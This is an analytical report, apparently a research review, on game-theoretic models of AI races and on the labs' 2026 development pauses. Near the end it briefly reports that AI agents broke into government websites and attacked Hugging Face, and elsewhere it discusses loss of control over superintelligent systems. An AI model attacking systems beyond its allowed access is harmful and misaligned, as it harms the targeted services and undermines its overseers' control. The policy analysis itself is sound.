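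The post shows that a lab with no rivals can offset more than the whole gain from safety research. In an invented example, a lab values a safe outcome at 1 + c and a catastrophe at 0, where c is the capability of its system and 1 is the value of life without the system. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−c/R), where R is the amount of safety research available. The lab's payoff is highest at c = R − 1, or with no system at all if R is below 1.

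| Safety research (R) | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Lab's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |

More safety research makes any given system safer, but the lab builds a more capable one in response. This is rational for the lab because its own expected payoff rises. People who share the risk but not the benefits have less reason to welcome the research.

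The post compares this with flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. But once flying became common, further safety work greatly lowered the risk per flight, because a pilot gains very little from flying recklessly. So risk compensation is likely to be strong when fear of an accident keeps people far below the performance they would otherwise choose, and weak when they are already close to that level.

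### How rivals respond to a safety breakthrough

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety for performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe study this with their safety-performance trade-off (SPT) model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model, starting with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

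In the model, each level of safety limits how well a company can perform, and a breakthrough in safety research raises that limit. A company can use the breakthrough to become safer, perform better, or do some of both. Modeling Cooperation explains that competition can push companies so far towards performance that the breakthrough makes nobody safer. A company's risk still falls if it is at its performance boundary, beyond which extra performance is prohibitively expensive, because it can't convert the breakthrough into performance. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, since they are then probably at the boundary already.

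How much of the benefit disappears depends on the functional forms, as calculations for this report show. In them, two equal rivals compete in a logistic contest with m = 6 and an enmity of 0.9. Each rival chooses its performance k, and if it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability A × k. A is the danger per unit of performance, which safety research lowers.

This is the earlier logistic race between equal rivals, except that each unit of performance now costs A units of safety instead of one. The same calculation gives

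s = 2A/(me),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. As before, this is a true maximum. With A at 1, the risk is 63%. If research halves A, safety halves too and the risk rises to 81%, because the rivals raise their performance from 0.63 to 1.63.

The logistic form is responsible for this result. Between equal rivals with m at 6, an extra 0.01 of performance always raises a developer's chance of winning by about 3% of its current value. With enmity at 0.9, the developer will give up 2.7% of its safety in return. When A is 1, the extra performance costs 0.01 of safety, which is 2.7% of 0.37. When A is 0.5, it costs only 0.005, so the developer keeps going until its safety is down to 0.185. Both rivals end up worse off, with expected payoffs of 0.10 instead of 0.20. (The model gives performance no value except in winning the race, so it leaves out any benefit to users.)

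In a ratio contest, where only the ratio of the performances matters, the rivals double their performance when A halves, so the risk stays at re/(2 + re), where r is the contest's exponent. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses a ratio contest in which the most dangerous system determines the risk for everyone. Its equilibrium condition compares the percentage of safety lost with the percentage of performance gained, and holds for any relation between safety and performance. The condition implies that higher performance again fully offsets research that reduces the danger of every system by the same proportion, until the developers reach a limit on performance.

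Such a limit can reverse the result. Suppose k cannot exceed 0.8. If A is halved, the rivals would like to raise k to 1.63 but can only raise it to 0.8, so the risk falls from 63% to 40%.

| Relation between performance and danger | Contest | Limit on k | Risk when A = 1 | Risk when A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Logistic, m = 6 | None | 63% | 81% |
| Straight line | Ratio, r = 2 | None | 47% | 47% |
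| Straight line | Logistic, m = 6 | 0.8 | 63% | 40% |
| Straight line | Ratio, r = 2 | 0.8 | 47% | 40% |
| Exponential | Logistic, m = 6 | 0.8 | 55% | 33% |

Even with the limit, a small safety improvement can raise the risk in the logistic contest. As A falls from 1, the risk first climbs to 68%, and it drops below 63% only once research has removed about 21% of the danger. The effect also depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.3, the rivals take no risk when A is 1, but halving A makes them go to the limit, and the risk rises to 40%. The same technique therefore lowers the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies but raises it when they are only mildly hostile, which fits Modeling Cooperation's point about companies that care about safety.

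In the last row of the table, the safety level is exp(−Ak) instead of 1 − Ak. The two formulas almost agree when the danger is small, so a record of minor accidents would hardly help anyone choose between them. But under the exponential form, each extra 0.01 of performance removes about A percent of a developer's current safety, however unsafe its system already is, so if one step is worth taking, the next one is too. The rivals therefore take as much risk as they can when A is below me/2, which is 2.7 here, and no risk when A is above it. Research that lowers A from 3 to 2.5 raises the risk from zero to 86%, and every further reduction in A then lowers it.

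Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement can increase the total risk only if it applies at every level of performance and the contest has a particular form, and considers this highly unlikely in practice. The calculations support the point about the contest, since the risk rises in the logistic form but not in the ratio form. The benefit of a safety improvement can be partly offset under much weaker conditions, as this happens in both forms even with the limit on performance.

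### Which systems become safer

The analysis so far assumes that research lowers the danger of weak and powerful systems in the same proportion. Suppose instead that a new technique changes the probability of disaster from k to k², where k is the system's performance, with no limit on performance. This halves the danger of a system with a performance of 0.5 but does nothing for one with a performance of 1. In the logistic contest, the rivals raise their performance only from 0.63 to 0.70, and the risk falls from 63% to 48%. It would have fallen to 40% if they had not reacted. They offset only part of the gain because each further increase in performance now adds more risk than before.

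Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model of a race between two states that learn about a technology over time. A state at the second of the three knowledge levels can deploy either the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker one that it understands better. The table uses the settings from one of their charts, in which enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and each has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. The overall risks are this report's own calculations.

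| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both deploy the most powerful | 9% |
| 15% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | 16% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
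| 6% | The same | 6% |

The world is safest when the most powerful version is either very dangerous or hardly dangerous. In this example, even cutting its risk from 25% to 6% leaves the world slightly worse off. Stafford and colleagues prove that the overall risk can rise in this way when the two states are level, and find the same by calculating many cases in which one is ahead. At higher enmity, states deploy the most powerful version even when it is quite dangerous, so making it safer is more likely to help.

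Research on the weaker version has a very different effect. By the same method, if the risk of the weaker version falls from 5% to 2% and the most powerful version stays at 18%, the overall risk drops from 9% to 3%. The improvement also leads evenly matched states to prefer the weaker version to the more dangerous one. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by working on a less potent technology. They also suggest holding back small advances in the safety of the most powerful weapons until they add up to a large one. Their example is autonomous weapons. Major militaries have avoided these for fear of terrible mistakes, but a partial improvement might persuade them to use them. Stafford and colleagues don't claim that sharing safety research is always harmful.

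The kind of safety gain also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. A higher risk of disaster for firms that get ahead of that research does too, so a technique that lowers this risk could encourage racing.

Safety research clearly helps in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, but not enough to replace limits on speed. If a rule requires three racing labs to raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With a coordinated pace, it is about 4%.

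Governments could also subsidise the more careful developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that such subsidies do not reliably improve safety unless the recipients are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

### When the laggard gambles

In several models, a lopsided race is safer than a close one. The leader in the Armstrong model becomes more careful as its lead grows, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) cites 1980s studies of research races in which laggards become discouraged. In the earlier logistic example with m at 4 and enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.65 makes the laggard less careful but the leader much more careful. The overall risk is 25%, compared with 44% for equal developers.

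Stafford and colleagues find that a gap between bitter rivals can be more dangerous than a tie. Their result depends on how much a state hates losing and how good its less advanced technology is. In an example calculated here with the settings of another of their charts, states learn slowly, with a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period. Deploying the weaker version of the technology ends the race 14% of the time, whoever deploys it. The leader has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard understands the technology less well, so it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster.

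The laggard's attempt looks like a terrible gamble. But the leader is trying to win in every period, so a laggard that waits will almost certainly lose. What matters to the laggard is whether it would rather have the race end through the leader's attempt or through its own:

- With enmity at 0.6, the leader's attempt costs the laggard 0.63 on average when it ends the race, and the laggard's own attempt costs it 0.79. The laggard waits.
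- With enmity at 0.9, the leader's attempt costs the laggard 0.91. Its own still costs 0.79, because enmity does not affect the cost of a disaster. The laggard gambles.

If the laggard catches up, it can deploy the same version with a 1% risk instead of 11%. Neither state then finds the more powerful version worth using, so the overall risk falls sharply.

| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk with a gap | Risk with a tie |
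|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Gambles | 41% | 7% |

A less capable laggard is less dangerous. If the weaker version ended the race only 12% of the time and the risks stayed the same, the laggard would win 1% of its attempts, and it would wait even with enmity at 0.9. Stafford and colleagues conclude that the worst laggard is desperate but still capable enough to have a chance of winning. Such a laggard can also make the leader more reckless, because the leader may want to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

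They prove the general pattern for some ranges of the other settings. It depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the weaker version ends the race. If this product is above a certain threshold, a gap is riskier than a tie. Below the threshold, a tie is riskier, and if the product is lower still, neither state deploys anything until it is safe. They report similar results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and when there are more than two states.

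With enmity at 0.6, the tie in the example is only 0.1 percentage points riskier than the gap. The difference can be larger when states learn quickly. In the earlier chart's settings, with the most powerful version at 25%, the risk is 4% with a gap and 9% with a tie.

The low risk of a tie between bitter rivals also depends on the assumption that states have only two versions of the technology to choose from. In the model, the state with the more powerful version acts first, and states with equally powerful versions have an even chance of doing so. If a tied state could instead choose a version one-tenth of the way from the weaker one to the more powerful one, in both risk and power, it would always act first. With enmity at 0.9, its expected payoff would rise from −0.487 to −0.483, so both states choosing the weaker version would no longer be an equilibrium. The rival could respond with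 a slightly riskier and more powerful version, as with the cliff in the Armstrong model. The risk of a tie might stay low if a slight edge in power gave a state only a slightly better chance of acting first.

The finding that desperate laggards take more risks seems more robust than the finding that a tie is safe. The laggard in the logistic race also cuts back on safety, and an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also supports the finding. The models differ on whether the leader's extra caution offsets this added risk.

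Stafford and colleagues advise against using these results as a general guide to whether other countries should help a laggard catch up or a leader pull away. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a dangerous technology.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also close a gap deliberately by publishing its findings. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately. They then stay permanently tied, but unlike equal rivals in the Armstrong model, none can get ahead by taking more risk. Each lab's research also advances every other lab, so each bears all the danger that its own research adds. Real labs don't meet this condition, because they keep some findings private and release others late.

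A leader might still share some of its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a laggard stops its own research and the leader gives it older discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

Two states accumulate discoveries by paying for research, which can also cause accidents that harm both. Each discovery brings a steady benefit, which the states share if both have made the discovery and the leader keeps if only it has. Any new discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage at the loser's expense. Under the deal, the laggard stops research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If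 either state breaks these terms, the deal ends for good and they go back to competing.

The laggard gains technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. There are also fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting. But each side has to prefer the deal to a race. A laggard that is close behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader that is far ahead would rather keep its discoveries, because it has little to fear from a race. In one case that Stafford and Trager plot, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard refuses if the lead is one discovery, and the leader refuses if it is three or more.

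This pattern, called the Goldilocks effect, appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. If ordinary discoveries are worth less, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because the laggard gives up or accepts a deal. If they are worth too much, no gap prevents a race.

Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refuses to share, whatever the gap between it and the laggard, because a race no longer threatens it enough to make sharing worthwhile. This is consistent with the finding that enmity makes one-shot races more dangerous, since the leader in a one-shot race cannot share in exchange for the laggard's restraint.

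Paying the laggard money can fail where sharing knowledge works. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind each year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise. Money works better in some other cases, and in some settings it is the only possible basis for a deal.

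The deal can survive poor monitoring. If the laggard can do research in secret, cheating may still not be worthwhile when the breakthrough is far away or accidents would do great harm. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can promise to share one discovery at fixed intervals. But a leader that has the bad luck to find nothing new eventually runs out of discoveries to share, and the deal may then collapse because the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

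Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first US and Soviet drafts focused on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final version, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968, promised these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager argue that the superpowers made this concession because some of the countries were close to having weapons, and that most countries accepted it because they were still far enough from having them.

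The historical evidence is mixed. One historian they cite denies that the treaty was meant as such a bargain, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the treaty requires a large gap in capability, while Stafford and Trager's requires a moderate one. Since the same treaty can illustrate both models, it gives little reason to prefer either.

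## Is racing the best choice whatever the rival does?

Opponents of a moratorium on advanced AI often argue that a country that stops will be overtaken. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a one-sided pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In game theory terms, such critics think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

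Some models of AI races are prisoner's dilemmas and others are not. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how much danger one racer creates and how much a second one adds.

### Four games from one set of payoffs

Suppose two equally able developers each choose to race or pause. A winner gets 1, a loser gets 0.5 (so enmity is 0.5), and a disaster gives both 0. A developer that races alone wins. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. The risk of disaster is d₁ if one races, d₂ if both do, and zero if neither does.

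Two developers that pause therefore expect 0.75 each. A lone racer expects 1 − d₁, and its rival expects half of that. Two racers expect 0.75 × (1 − d₂) each. The tables below, calculated for this report, show that changing only the two risks produces four different games. Each pair of payoffs lists A's first.

With d₁ at 0.2 and d₂ at 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
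|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| **A races** | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.525, 0.525 |

When d₁ is 0.3 and d₂ is 0.4, the game is a stag hunt, in which each developer wants to do whatever the other does. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.70 |
| **A races** | 0.70, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.45 |

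When d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.6, the game is chicken. Each developer wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| **A races** | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30 |

With d₁ at 0.3 and d₂ at 0.6, pausing is dominant:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.70 |
| **A races** | 0.70, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.30 |

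If d₁ is below 0.25, a developer should race against a rival that pauses. Against a rival that races, it should race if its own entry adds less than (1 − d₁)/3 to the risk, a threshold of about 0.27 when d₁ is 0.2. In both cases, the choice depends on how much danger the developer's own decision adds. The total danger can be high in a prisoner's dilemma because each developer adds only part of it.

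The classification also depends on the other assumptions, which the next table changes one at a time. In the last column, a pause means that nobody ever builds the technology, which each developer values at 0.5, the same as losing.

| d₁, d₂ | Original game | Enmity of 0.9 | Enmity of 0.2 | Lone racer wins only 80% of the time | Mutual pause is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Pausing dominant | Stag hunt | Racing dominant and better for both |
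| 0.3, 0.4 | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Pausing dominant | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2, 0.6 | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Pausing dominant | Pausing dominant | Chicken |
| 0.3, 0.6 | Pausing dominant | Prisoner's dilemma | Pausing dominant | Pausing dominant | Chicken |

With enmity at 0.9, all four games become prisoner's dilemmas, and with enmity at 0.2, pausing is dominant in all four. Higher enmity always favours racing in this game, but the type of game varies across reasonable assumptions.

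### When the cost of disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a disaster both sides share would not deter everyone from racing, however bad it is.

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI. It is worth V to the winner, and deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the two states expect:

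- Leader (the state that deploys): πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A state prefers leading to following when leading has the larger payoff. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out, and the state deploys whenever V is above I/π.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. A state then prefers to lead if V is above 12.5, but it expects a loss from deploying unless V is above 37.5. At a V of 30, for example, leading is worth −6 and following −20. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region. If D doubles, the region still starts at 12.5 but extends to 62.5, so a worse disaster widens the range in which states race at an expected loss without deterring any of them.

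The algebra is right, but it compares deploying with holding back while the rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. Tan says openly that the model treats the rival's acceleration as the default and not as a choice that can be deterred. The comparison omits the outcome in which nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 to each state. Tan contrasts the model with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting means survival and a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive.

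To see how much depends on this premise, suppose instead that if a state waits, its rival deploys with probability r, and otherwise nobody does. The state should then deploy only if V is above [I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D]/π. The table gives this threshold, calculated for this report.

| Chance that the rival deploys (r) | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |

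The cancellation is exact only when the rival is certain to deploy. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back, the prospect of a large enough disaster deters a state from deploying. Inside the suicide region, the states are then in something like a stag hunt, because each prefers to deploy if the other will and to wait otherwise.

Tan's premise can be defended for a race that unfolds over time. If AGI keeps becoming more valuable, each state may expect the other to deploy as soon as that is profitable, and so want to deploy just before it does. But the comparison of the leader's and follower's payoffs leaves out a benefit of waiting. It takes both payoffs at the same date, although π rises with the time spent on safety research in Tan's model.

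The disaster term also returns if the two systems are not equally safe. With D at 100, a state that thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's 70% would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying first. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium. By the same formula, a state that thinks its rival's system is 90% safe waits until V reaches 25. Greater danger therefore makes a state deploy sooner if it trusts its own system more than its rival's, and later if it doesn't.

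Tan's remedies are to make the deploying state liable for unsafe deployment or to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower 40% of the prize raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two states combined.

### When a second racer adds no danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, representing disaster, when AGI arrives. This loss cancels out of a country's decision only if its rival accelerates, because the country then suffers it whichever programme it chooses.

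Let x be the chance that a country on the baseline programme beats one that accelerates. Accelerating against a baseline rival brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) at a cost of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the cost, and a stag-hunt coordination game if the cost exceeds the gain. With A = 1, B = 0.5 and x = 0.1, the gain is 0.2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 0.2.

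If the rival accelerates, the country bears the cost c whatever it does, so c cancels out, as D does in Tan's model. Accelerating is then always the best response, which rules out both chicken and the game in which pausing is dominant. Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as unrealistic in their model because it would require, among other things, that the baseline country be more likely to win. But if a second accelerating country adds to the danger, chicken can arise without such unrealistic conditions. For example, the game is chicken if accelerating brings a gain of 0.2, the first country to accelerate adds a cost of 0.1, and the second adds a further 0.3. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among their model's limitations, along with the assumptions that both countries have the same payoffs, information and perceptions of the risks.

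How much danger a second racer adds is an empirical question. If each racer deploys a system and the systems fail independently, the original payoffs above produce a prisoner's dilemma when each system's risk is below 25% and a stag hunt when it is between 25% and 33%. Above 33%, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does. The game is never chicken, because that would require racers to make each other more dangerous, perhaps by cutting more corners or by going to war.

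### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant cognitive work) can serve a state's own interests. Each of two states either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. The 15% risk from racing is an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. The payoffs are those of the earlier race models, except that the winner's advantage W replaces enmity and a disaster is worth −C to both states instead of 0, so it can be worse than a total defeat.

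The contest is logistic, with decisiveness m = 1/σ, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10. Racing while the other state pauses is equivalent to having 0.15 more capability. σ measures how much luck affects which state wins. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations one of the states always wins.

Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. It should join a pausing rival if

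C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

The table applies these conditions to equally capable states, at the three settings that the paper plots.

| Winner's advantage (W) | σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
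| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In each row, both states race if C is below the lower value and both pause if it is above the higher value. Between the two values, the game is a stag hunt. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of zero when W is 1, so it races. The case for a moratorium therefore depends on governments considering a disaster much worse than losing to their rival.

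The answer also depends on what a pause involves. With σ at 0.1, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable state that races. If both pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. The "moratorium" is closer to a slow and careful programme than to a ban, and the two states together lose nothing by it. Limiting states to a yes-or-no choice also makes a joint pause easier to sustain. If they could choose any level of safety, two equally capable states would stay fully paused in the first row only if C were at least 4, because a state could gain from a small cut in safety even where it would not gain from a full race.

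A lead can make a moratorium harder to reach. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, two equal states are in a stag hunt. If one state leads by 0.2, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard will race because pausing would leave it only a 12% chance of winning. The paper calls this Subversion.

The paper argues that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show concern, but they don't measure how much worse a government thinks a disaster would be than defeat, which is what C represents. The paper accepts that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. It has not been peer reviewed, and its model leaves out repeated decisions, states that keep developing AI after losing, and conflicts within governments.

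### The argument from the case for racing

Without estimating any of these numbers, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They adopt two premises from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

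They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic, and progress sudden enough to give one state such an advantage would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Secrecy does not easily avoid these dangers, because rivals will keep up if spies can steal the research and will have more reason to attack if spies cannot.

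Katzke and Futerman conclude that neither state would build superintelligence if it trusted the other not to, provided the danger is more than negligible. This follows if states want only security, because winning is then worth no more than a mutual pause, and any risk makes pausing the better response to a rival's pause. But a state that also wants supremacy gains by winning alone, and with the original payoffs above, it races against a pausing rival unless d₁ is at least 0.25. The argument is therefore weaker against someone who wants to dominate than against someone who wants to race out of fear.

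Even a state that wants only security may race if it does not trust its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it builds one. Katzke and Futerman assume their premises for the sake of argument and take no position on how likely loss of control is.

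They add that restraint requires only modest trust because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. In their example, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the second number in each cell is the row player's.) The state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. In the stag hunt with risks of 0.3 and 0.4, it needs to be 67% sure that its rival will hold back.

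A wider gap between the two equilibria does not always lower how sure a developer must be that its rival will pause. If the risks are 0.26 and 0.42, the gap grows slightly, from 0.30 to 0.315, but the developer has to be 87% sure, because racing alone is now almost as good as pausing together. The developer therefore gains little by trusting its rival and could still lose a lot. Verification may need to be much better than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

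### Repeated decisions and a race that ends

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate if they play it repeatedly. Under a strategy called grim trigger, each side pauses until the other races, and then races forever. This threat can keep both sides pausing if they care enough about the future and don't know when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, both will race in it, so neither has anything to lose by racing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both race from the start.

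An AI race may end once one side succeeds, so Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. When both programmes earn the same income in the meantime, a grim trigger sustains restraint if the cost c is greater than the gain from accelerating alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. A programme that cheats keeps its advantage for only one round before the other also accelerates, so it benefits only if AGI arrives in that round.

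With the earlier gain of 0.2 and a cost of 0.1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, restraint can last if the chance that AGI arrives is below 50% per round. At 10%, cheating brings an expected gain of 0.02 at a cost of 0.1. At 60%, the expected gain is 0.12, so the threat of that cost no longer deters cheating. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI is close, which is also when it matters most.

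Restraint fails even sooner if both countries can see that moment coming. Suppose they know that the chance of arrival will rise from 10% to 60% on a certain date and stay there. Both will race from then on, so the threat can't deter racing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so restraint collapses from the start. Uncertainty about the date could prevent this. In a stag hunt the problem doesn't arise, because pausing together is an equilibrium even in the last round. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of arrival would probably change as knowledge accumulates.

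If faster development earns more income before AGI arrives, cheating becomes more attractive. But if two careful programmes earn more than two hasty ones during that time, the developers have more to lose from a breakdown in cooperation.

Verification helps by shortening the time a cheater has before its rival responds. With a 10% chance of arrival per round, the threat in this example still deters cheating if detection takes six rounds, but not if it takes seven. This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

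The effect of verification depends on the game. In a stag hunt, showing each side that the other has paused may be enough to keep both from racing. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if it knows the other has paused, so verification changes nothing without a penalty for racing. In chicken, transparency can do harm, because a developer that visibly commits to racing gives its rival a reason to pause, and both may try to commit first.

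Tan expects monitoring to reduce risk early in a race but increase it near the end. A leader that knows its rival is years behind has time to be careful, but a developer that is behind and sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

Monitoring can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms control agreements to this problem. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to monitor than AI in general, because it would require enormous data centres that other states could see. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.

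### The pauses of 2026

AI companies' behaviour gives some evidence of which game they think they are playing. On 12 September 2026, within a nine-hour span, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. That month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. It later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

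Anthropic then delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if safeguards were not ready.

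A company that believed it was in the simplest prisoner's dilemma, where any pause lets a rival win, would not have paused. But these pauses were limited. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and a delay of a few weeks may make little difference in a race that lasts for years. A company can also benefit from its own pause. Anthropic used the time to fix security weaknesses and make its models harder to steal.

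The companies' statements are at least as ambiguous. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure wide compliance. OpenAI researchers want common safety rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与"上限"限制*, the longer Chinese edition of the article. These statements fit a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. In all three games, players would want a rule that bound everyone, because both do better if both pause than if both race. The statements are evidence only against the view that pausing is best whatever rivals do.

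The companies might also want a law for other reasons. Competitors that agree to slow down could be accused of forming a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competition. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slower development benefits the labs financially because each new model costs so much more than the last. UA.News reports these motives alongside the safety arguments, and we cannot tell from the public statements alone which motives the companies have.

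The events are also an imperfect test of Tan's prediction that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten human survival, will not slow a race by themselves. Reports that the companies' AI agents had broken into government websites and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, drew attention to the calls for a slowdown. If these incidents led companies to pause, they count against the prediction, but Amodei denied that any incident had caused Anthropic's delay. The prediction also comes from a model of states, whose incentives may differ from those of companies.

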